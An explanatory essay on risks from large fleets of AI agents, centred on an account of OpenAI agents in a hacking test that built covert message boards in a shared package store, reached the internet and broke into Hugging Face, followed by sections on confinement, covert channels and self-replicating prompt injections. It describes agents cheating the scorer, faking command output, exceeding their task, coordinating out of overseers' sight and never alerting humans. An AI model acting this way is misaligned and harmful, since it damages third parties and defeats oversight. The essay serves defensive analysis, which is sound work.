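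- Copies might lack self-interest. Large human groups suffer from free riders, who leave the work to others, but identical minds with one goal would have no reason to do so.
- Copies would misunderstand each other less, because they attach the same meanings to words.
- A skill that one of them has learned could be passed to all the others.

Today's agents already have the first advantage, as far as their operator's hardware allows. The others are less certain. Sotala wrote that minds "might be constructed" without self-interest, which shows that perfect cooperation is possible but not that training will produce it. Even two instances with the same weights can pursue conflicting tasks for different users. The advantages also depend on how easily software minds can be modified.

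Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using an earlier forecast of the computing power a human-level system would need, Karnofsky (2022) calculated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the computers used to train such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 10,000 times the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest platform in August 2026. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

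More recently, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a lower estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the clusters of around 2027 to be able to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By either estimate, limited hardware will not keep fleets small for long.

Karnofsky considers the objection that AI systems held by many different companies and governments should balance each other. He replies that this balance gives no protection if the systems are willing to coordinate with each other against people. This follows, but it depends on coordination, which the essay assumes at the outset and leaves for later pieces to justify. A hundred million agents that each pursue a separate customer's task are a large source of accidents, but they are not acting together against people.

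*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), relies on a weaker assumption. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not AGI individually. For example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. The agents cooperate because it is useful and profitable, without any hostile intent.

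A network of connected agents could become more capable than its developers had tested for, and people might not notice, because safety tests usually examine one agent at a time. If the agents made enough important decisions, people also could not check them all. These worries are more convincing for present systems than a coordinated revolt, because companies are already connecting agents for ordinary business reasons. Any estimate of how much general ability the connections add is still hypothetical.

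### The case for many narrow agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar picture of AI. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services with limited tasks, and argued that this would be safer than one general agent with broad goals.

The subgoals that worried Babcock and colleagues, such as self-preservation, are useful only to an agent with a long-term goal. A program that translates one sentence has no use for them, however intelligent it is. Pursuing long-term subgoals during a task of limited scope and duration would waste resources, and developers can train systems to avoid that waste.

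This is a good reason to give instances short tasks and no memory. But the break-ins of 2026 show that a short task can still go badly wrong. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to solve a single hacking exercise. A goal for that run and an open route to it were enough, without any long-term ambition. So even when a limited task removes an agent's reasons to plan for the future, an operator still has to limit what the agent can do during the task.

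Drexler also argued that collusion is fragile. It is harder with more participants and with greater differences in their knowledge, abilities and roles, and easier when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. A designer could prevent it by having varied systems propose answers and other systems criticise them, with none of them remembering earlier problems.

A fleet of identical instances meets only some of these conditions. It is large, but its members are all alike, and many agents now keep memory files. The risk also depends on the type of harm. In Drexler's design, a single honest critic can expose a false answer, so collusion fails unless every critic takes part. If the harm is data theft, ten cooperating instances in a fleet of 30,000 may be enough, whatever the rest do.

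*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) takes the book's ideas seriously but questions many of its conclusions. Even so, the book's preference for narrow tasks has a clear practical advantage, as a small example shows.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and a task to do for each. It can use one agent with access to every customer's file, or 1,000 instances that can each open one file. In both designs, each task has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking every file the agent can open, so the chance of a leak across all 1,000 tasks is about 1%. A leak from the single agent exposes all 1,000 customers, so on average about ten are exposed. A leak from one of the separate instances exposes one customer, so the average is about 0.01.

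The narrow design is 1,000 times safer in this example, provided the instances fail separately. If one poisoned package makes them all leak, or if the instances can persuade each other to pass files along, the company loses every file under either design. Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate messages between agents more easily than the inner workings of one model. This advantage disappears if the agents communicate through a channel that nobody monitors.

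Adding instances is therefore dangerous mainly when they share causes of failure or work together, and dividing work among them is valuable mainly when they do neither. Drexler was right that designers can make collusion difficult, but Karnofsky's argument applies to fleets whose designers have not done so.

### What a risk assessment should state

An operator that reports only an average failure rate hides these differences. A useful assessment would give separate figures for individual instances, each shared cause of failure, and the whole fleet. The following entries are invented for a fleet with 30,000 runs a day and a weekly update.

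| Level | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The failure rate per run, the conditions of the test, and the most that one failure can damage | One run in 100,000; at worst, the loss of one project |
| Shared cause | How often it occurs, how many instances meet it, how many of those fail, and how long detection takes | One update in 1,000 is faulty; it reaches every instance, and 10% fail before anyone notices |
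| Whole fleet | The average, the size of a bad day and its likelihood, and what instances could do together | 0.73 failures a day on average; a 41% chance of a day with 3,000 failures within ten years; no test yet of cooperation |

The average of 0.73 failures a day consists of 0.3 independent failures and 0.43 from faulty updates. Anyone who saw only the average would expect a small, steady number of failures and wouldn't prepare for 3,000 in one day. The assessment should also include how each figure changes with the size of the fleet. Doubling this fleet would double the independent failures. A faulty update that now causes 3,000 failures in a day would cause 6,000, but such days would not become more frequent. The effect on cooperation could far more than double, and only a test with many instances running together could reveal it.

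An operator can estimate the failure rate for single instances from its own runs, and the share that fail under a trigger from staged tests, but the frequency of rare shared causes is mostly guesswork. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that no practical amount of testing can confirm the extremely low failure rates demanded of software on which lives depend, or establish that separately written versions fail independently at those rates.

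If a shared cause could do intolerable harm, the operator should therefore rely less on an estimate that it is rare and more on limiting how many instances it can reach. If the operator installs each update on 300 instances first and waits long enough for a fault to show, the faulty update in the table causes about 30 failures instead of 3,000.

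## What happened when about 1,200 separated agents found one another?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. They shared a package store, and about 1,200 of them used it to exchange messages. About 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July.

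### A test with separate sandboxes and one shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task names a target program and one flaw in it. An agent passes by capturing a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. The instructions told agents to use only the named flaw.

Each run had its own container and no direct internet connection. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package store, with one shared credential. OpenAI also switched off its production safeguards, as testers of hacking skill usually do.

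About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% were impossible, so either their estimate is too high or some agents had passed without using the intended flaw. An agent stuck on such a task could keep trying for days, and the package store was one of the few things it could access. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

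### The first board, May to July

The messages began two months before the attack, while OpenAI was training models. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't download. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the package store asking for it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't have to break into anything.

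On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw that made the store send requests on their behalf. They got some of the information they needed from the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the activity continued.

A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw in how the store renewed credentials and used it to make themselves administrators. A security tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June. The responders worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

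A stronger response came only after an outage. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store, and the responders fixing it found the unauthorised administrator. By 6 July they had rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw behind the takeover. The rebuild also erased the board. But the people in charge of incident response did not yet know the board existed or understand why it mattered, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

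Erasing the messages did not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents that used improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. New instances therefore probably tended to look for improvised channels from the start, even though the board was gone.

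### From the second board to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight on 8 July. That day they started new message boards in the rebuilt store, this time writing their messages as folder names. The permissions for installing packages were enough to do this.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task starts what becomes the main board |
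| 9 July | Agents take over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal is running, and use it as an outside base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A file-disclosure flaw makes a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | A code-injection flaw lets an agent run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
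| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 12 July | The remaining agents demonstrate administrator-level access to more of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Agents download private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |

METR could not find out why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. It suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs.

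Altogether, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal chat. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never reached a product.

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding solutions. METR says that within hours of starting the main board, agents had already worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they had read the published paper on the test and expected a scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

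OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model judged that about 60% joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not inspect these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. But if the classification is roughly right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

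### Eight days before the alarm

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own computers, to review more than 17,000 actions.

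On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, eight days after the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials, OpenAI raised its own alarm because agents were breaking into its internal systems. Some of them were using key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

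### What the group could do that one agent could not

The 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. METR believes the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It adds that this is hard to establish without experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

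The simplest advantage was that the agents could pool their discoveries. One agent found the access tokens and later the file-disclosure flaw. A second agent reproduced the attack and posted a version others could use. Hundreds then dropped their other projects and joined in. A newcomer could build on all of this, as in the earlier example of the four obstacles.

They also divided the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack and developed rules for shared equipment. For example, an "owner" looked after a file, and others could ask for a "hold" or a "veto" before an agent changed it.

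Projects could outlast the agents that started them. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder met a newcomer that had the same task and far more time left. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the coordinator that sent those hundreds of assignments. Each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so agents could not watch the scorer work. To observe it, some left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. One program reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

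Most unexpectedly, agents adopted goals that did not help with their own tasks. A reporting program could interfere with scoring and cause the agent that wrote it to fail. Other experiments could destroy the target program an agent needed to pass. Coordinators looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that hesitated had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective."

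METR saw almost no free riding, which somewhat supports Sotala's idea that copies might work together without self-interest. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they thought their tasks were impossible or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own shortly before submitting, because the risk to its score seemed too high. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

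### Agents that refused, and agents that collided

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did.

There were exceptions. One agent recognised another's uploads as malicious and decided not to take part. A second had gained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but chose not to use it, though it kept using the stolen credentials. A third found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the access tokens and the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around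 security), and the third agent obeyed.

No agent warned a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could give future agents an obvious way to report problems, but some might still decide that reporting isn't part of their task.

The group was also often clumsy. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files even though it had asked for a hold. An agent volunteered to test a way of resetting its container and never reported back, and the others concluded that the damage was permanent. By 13 July, accidental impersonation had become enough of a problem that agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one acted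 on a signed message without checking the signature.

These collisions made the group less effective but did little to reveal it, except during the outage of 4 July, when the agents' own traffic led OpenAI's responders to the store.

### Which safeguard would have broken the chain?

Giving each instance its own credential would have made it easier to see who was writing, but it would not have been enough to keep the agents separated, because they could still have read one another's folder names in the store. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, and agents built a larger board within days.

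The evidence is better for a firewall on the far side of the store. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out through the store instead. Similar controls on the far side of the store would probably have kept this agent off the internet, unless it found another flaw. They would not have stopped the agents from talking to each other or attacking OpenAI's own systems.

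OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the hacking. But they would also have flagged the legitimate parts of ExploitGym, so OpenAI can't simply leave them on during a test of hacking skill. A more selective option is OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

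OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current monitoring, which covers a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and going beyond their task. But if the alert had come only a little over a day before the breach, the agents would already have been on the internet for about two days.

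The claim was also made in hindsight. OpenAI improved its searches after learning what this incident looked like, and a monitor tuned to one incident may miss the next. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the system, so outsiders can't tell whether staff would have picked out this alert from the rest. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

The two accounts also disagree about the records a monitor might use. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a command's output. All were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read different records from the ones METR received.

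An earlier alarm might not have changed the outcome. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and the responders correctly identified the message board and the route into the network. Stopping the run then would have required no new technology, and it would have given OpenAI time to study the board before launching the July tests. It might not have prevented a second board, because the model had already learned to look for one.

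### How much the investigators could check

Three people carried out the outside investigation: two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also published the report. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the exact action that posted them. The figures for the size of the group are therefore fairly reliable, though the labels for individual motives are less so.

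Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise them. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it worried a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

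The investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also did not examine the training in May or the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events and of the decision of 27 June.

### A warning about control, or a badly built test?

Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes the incident as the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long feared, in which an AI escapes its test environment and does real damage. OpenAI has used the same phrase. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the incident the first cyberattack by autonomous agents. He asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents did and provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences.

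Others blame the test. Jacobs reports that some security researchers pointed to human error and a poorly isolated environment. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* just after OpenAI disclosed the incident. He stresses that the company had switched off its guardrails and that the system was cheating on a test, without any high-level goal of its own. He still thinks the attack should be a wake-up call, because nobody can guarantee that guardrails will hold.

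The scoring may have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in *Fortune*. If a pass scores one point and any failure scores zero, an agent that can't solve its task raises its expected score by cheating whenever it has any chance of getting away with it. If being caught scored minus one and admitting defeat still scored zero, cheating would raise the expected score only when the chance of success was above 50%.

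Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. But the marks in a test don't change a model by themselves, so they can't explain where the tendency to cheat came from. OpenAI traces the tendency to training, in which some agents had earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI's summary of the incident also lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a subject it examines. Letting agents report that a task has no solution, and giving them some credit when they are right, would remove part of the incentive to cheat.

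Poor engineering explains the impossible tasks, the shared store and the run that nobody stopped. But a simple mistake in the settings doesn't explain how agents found previously unknown flaws, or why most of the agents on the board joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the evidence does not show them trying to preserve themselves or seize power. They rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and the attack faded when their runs ended and Hugging Face shut them out.

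OpenAI lost control in the ordinary sense, since its agents attacked another company for three days without its knowledge. The problem is probably not limited to one badly built test. In AISI's trials that same month, which used a different environment and mostly another company's model, later agents found and used what an earlier one had left on GitHub.

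## How can instances be kept from influencing one another?

An instance can influence another without leaving its sandbox by changing something the other can observe. OpenAI's agents did this through a shared package store. Computer scientists defined this problem, and a strict standard for solving it, decades before AI agents existed.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Suppose the program calculates taxes. The customer can keep it away from other files, but it has to read the tax records, and it could secretly pass them to its author. Wrong answers would at least give the customer evidence of a fault, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and sorted the channels through which data could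 leave into three kinds:

- A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, either at once or later. A temporary file is enough.
- A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, with extra information encoded in it. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which could carry a few bits of data even in a restricted form.
- A covert channel is something not meant to carry information at all. The program could alternate between heavy and light work, and another program could read the pattern from the computer's speed.

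The folder names that OpenAI's agents used as messages were a storage channel in Lampson's scheme. Many engineers now also count hidden uses of storage as covert channels.

A program that can only read a file may still be able to use it to send a message. Some systems don't let anyone write to a file while another program has it open. A program can signal a one or a zero by opening the file or leaving it closed, and a second program can read the signal by checking whether the file is busy. Lampson's remedy was to have the system give the confined program its own copy to go on reading when somebody else wants to write to the file, so the writer never learns that anyone had it open.

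The simplest rule would forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even a request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed trusting the operating system and requiring any other program that a confined program calls to be either trustworthy or confined itself. Under this rule, OpenAI should have either made its package store trustworthy or confined it as tightly as the agents.

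### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a standard called non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second can see.

For two instances, A and B, let *w* be the complete sequence of actions by everyone on the system, and let *w*′ be the same sequence without A's actions. A does not interfere with B if

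what B sees after *w* = what B sees after *w*′

for every possible *w*. Suppose A can create and delete a certain file, and the file doesn't exist at the start. Under non-interference, the system must always tell B that the file doesn't exist, whatever A has done since.

OpenAI's package store failed this test as soon as one agent could create a folder that another could list. The test covers accidental influence as well as deliberate signals, so it didn't matter whether anyone meant the folder's name as a message. An operator can also apply it to groups, asking whether a thousand instances together affect another instance.

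To look for interference, the operator could run an instance twice, once while the other instances are active and once with them switched off. Everything else has to stay the same, including the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. Any difference in what the instance receives means another instance has influenced it. If there is no difference, the operator has ruled out interference only for that sequence of actions.

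Goguen and Meseguer deliberately did not assume that influence passes along a chain. A policy can let A send work to a reviewer and the reviewer send approved work to B, while forbidding A to affect B directly. Most useful arrangements between agents need this kind of exception.

Even perfect non-interference would not prevent common-cause failures, since instances with the same weights can make the same mistake without exchanging anything.

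### Why operators narrow channels instead

Instances on the same hardware compete for processors, memory and network capacity, so one instance's work can slow another's. Lecture notes from Portland State University (2007) identify shared resources as the root of covert channels and add that sharing them more efficiently increases the risk. The notes quote Steven Lipner, who concluded in 1975 that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

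One idea was to give each program a clock that advances only with its own work, so that it can't tell when other programs slow it down. According to Purdue University slides on Lipner's paper, this may be impossible because users can also tell time from outside the system. An agent that can load a web page also has access to an outside clock.

The operator can also reserve a fixed share of the hardware for each instance, even when the instance is idle. If instances are busy a fifth of the time, this may require up to five times as many processors as perfect sharing would.

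Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a covert channel can carry. Suppose an instance can signal one bit a second by slowing down a shared server, which is about 11 kilobytes, or roughly 1,800 words, a day. If the operator adds enough random delay to cut the rate a hundredfold, the instance can send only about 18 words a day. Like a cap on outbound bandwidth, this limit protects model weights far better than short secrets. At the reduced rate, a 128-bit secret key would still leak in under four hours, but a 1,000-gigabyte set of weights would take about 250,000 years even at one bit a second.

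OpenAI's agents used notes, folder names and web addresses as channels, all of which are less subtle than a server's speed. Lipner thought operators could close channels of this kind with little effort, so it makes sense to start with them.

### What instances share

Agents can turn a shared place into a communication channel without planning to. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found it and realised they could use the same place to collaborate.

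| Shared item | How one instance may affect another | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of downloads | A file loads faster if another instance has already fetched it | Fill the cache before the runs, then make it read-only | No unexpected files |
| Package store | Uploads and folder names carry notes | Read-only access, with separate credentials for the few instances that publish | Most instances can't share a package they have built |
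| Code repository | Comments and settings carry instructions | A private copy for each instance, and a review before merging | Duplicate work and conflicting changes |
| Documents | Hidden text passes from a source into a new document | A read-only snapshot and a separate folder for results | Somebody has to combine the results |
| Memory files | A note from one run changes the next | A wipe between runs, or separate memory for each task | The agent has to relearn things |
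| Tickets | One instance acts on another's comment | Fixed fields, sent through a service that checks and logs them | No room for an unusual problem |
| Public web | Instances post text that others find | Saved copies of pages, or a filtering proxy | Old information and no online services |

Separate credentials help the operator to trace messages but, as the incident at OpenAI showed, do not close a channel by themselves.

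Read-only access stops an instance from leaving messages but doesn't protect it from what it reads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms (2026)* found that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems built on language models, the reverse of what traditional models of data integrity assume. A malicious note becomes dangerous only when a harness loads it into an agent's context, and its position there affects whether it works. An operator should therefore be especially careful with files that the harness loads automatically.

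The public web is the hardest thing to make read-only. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Agents Escape OpenAI's Control*, which relays a Reuters report, describes agents that OpenAI had allowed only to read public sources. The non-profit CivAI found that the agents used at least 18 websites to exchange data between May and July 2026. The sites researchers identified included wikis, text-storage sites and link-shortening services at two universities.

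A request to read a web page can also store information. A link shortener, for example, saves each address it shortens. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which agents encode messages in web addresses that appear on a shared index page. A proxy that blocks only file uploads would miss both. Giving agents saved copies of web pages avoids the problem, but agents can't use those copies to look up today's prices or test a live service.

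### The cost in speed and cooperation

The system can keep one read-only copy of the files that all instances need, and make a private copy of a file only when an instance changes it. If each of 30,000 instances needs 500 megabytes of packages, giving each one a complete copy would take up 15 terabytes. With a shared copy, the extra storage depends on how much the instances change, which is usually far less.

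The loss of cooperation is harder to avoid. Suppose 20 instances are repairing different parts of one program, and one of them renames a function that the others use. If it can't tell them, they may all waste time on errors caused by the change. OpenAI trains and sells systems in which agents on the same task talk to each other through an official tool, and it doesn't regard communication as a problem in itself. It believes that training agents to communicate in this way also led to the unauthorised communication.

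A mediated channel keeps some of the benefit of communication between instances. The instances send messages to a separate service, which confirms that sender and recipient belong to the same task, limits message length and records everything. For messages between different tasks, the service could accept only reports chosen from a fixed list. A choice from 1,000 possible reports carries at most about ten bits, so a single report can't contain a password or a new instruction. An agent couldn't use the list to describe an unusual problem, but this matters less between tasks, where agents have little reason to communicate.

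### How an instruction spreads

A message can spread by itself if it persuades each agent that reads it to pass it on. Whether it keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of new agents that each affected agent goes on to affect.

Suppose 20 agents read what an affected agent writes, and each has a 4% chance of adopting the instruction. Then R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64, and so on. The average outbreak, including the first agent, is

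1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

At 6%, R is 1.2, so the average number of newly affected agents grows by 20% each round. A single affected agent leads to an average of about 38 new ones in round 20. This assumes the fleet is large and most readers have not yet seen the message.

An outbreak can still die out by chance while only a few agents are affected, as happens about two times in three in this example. An operator might see two small outbreaks end by themselves and wrongly conclude that none can grow. The average outbreak size also rises steeply just below the threshold. At an adoption rate of 4.9%, R is 0.98 and the average outbreak reaches 50 agents.

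Influence spreads more easily when a few instances have far more connections than the rest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers? (2026)*, a study of academic trading systems built on language models, draws on older research on computer viruses. In those models, an infection persists only if computers make contact often enough, relative to how quickly people clean them, to exceed a threshold. That threshold falls towards zero in networks where a few members have very many connections. If 4% of readers adopt what an agent writes, an agent with ten readers affects 0.4 others on average, while one that writes to a company-wide channel with 1,000 readers affects 40, so the operator should protect the second agent first.

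How long an agent stays affected matters as much as how many agents read its output. *AgentWorm (2026)* models a network in which each agent contacts five others per cycle and operators clean up 5% of the affected agents per cycle. An affected agent then lasts about 20 cycles and makes about 100 contacts, so an adoption rate slightly above 1% is enough for a lasting outbreak. The much higher adoption rates measured in the study's experiments put its equivalent of the reproduction number, R, between 21 and 32. By the same formula, cleaning up half of the affected agents per cycle would only reduce R to about 1.6 to 2.4.

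These projections assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, which isn't true of any real network. But they show why a wipe between runs is useful. If the operator in this example wiped every instance after one cycle, each would make only five contacts, and the instruction would need an adoption rate above 20% to keep spreading. The operator would also have to clean the shared storage, or new instances would pick up the instruction from it.

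### Evidence that instructions can copy themselves

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, gave an early demonstration, called Morris II, of a prompt spreading between AI assistants. They tested email assistants that look up old messages when writing new ones. A planted message made an assistant reveal confidential data and include the planted text in the email it sent. The recipient's assistant stored that email, later retrieved it and did the same.

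Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in commercial products. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to outside services that could let planted text spread through a user's inbox. OpenAI fixed it in December 2025. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, describes hidden instructions that Microsoft's Copilot could copy from a source document into the one it was writing. The new document could then affect others, even after somebody deleted the original.

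OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models were vulnerable to what it calls self-replicating prompt injections. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found them that June while using GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6. The attacker's goal was to make a model repeat the injected text where others could read it.

In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer a personal trainer's email and arrange a session. The email also contained a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The assistant did both, so its reply also contained the hidden request. In a second case, a false warning inside a data set led a model to delete its report and copy the attack into a file. In a third, a trail of Slack messages gradually drew a model away from its task until it forwarded the planted message.

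These attacks worked on models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that every action used simulated tools. The examples show that copying can happen, but they don't give the adoption rate or the number of readers in a real network, so nobody can calculate R from them.

OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacks it uses in training. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, fails one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on direct injections. If training also made agents adopt other agents' instructions one-sixth as often, an adoption rate of 6% would fall to 1%, and R in the earlier example would fall from 1.2 to 0.2. That is far from certain, because an instruction from a fellow agent is a different kind of text from a direct injection.

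The best evidence from a large group suggests that agents influence one another much more often in some conditions. Nearly all the established agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. But they had already chosen to use the board, and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so an office assistant would presumably be much less receptive.

### Green's argument about personal agents

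Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks these findings, taken together, are bad for everyone else. In Green (2026), *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, he writes that he has not seen a self-replicating injection in the wild. But in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that "the two halves of a worm" already exist. One is text that can take over an agent, and the other is an agent that will pass that text to another agent.

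Green's example is the incident at OpenAI. He asks the reader to replace the shared package store with email, Slack, shared documents or WhatsApp, and OpenAI's agents with personal assistants that belong to different people. Each assistant may have an excellent sandbox, but the sandbox has to let its owner's mail through. Mail is a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, so a stronger sandbox doesn't close it.

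Lemmer-Webber (2026) had expected a worm sooner. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* appeared in March, after an attacker corrupted a software package so that it installed an AI agent on about 4,000 machines. That attack did not spread from agent to agent, and almost seven months later Green had still seen no real case of a worm. This is some reassurance, but not much, because people have only recently begun to give personal agents access to their mail and messages.

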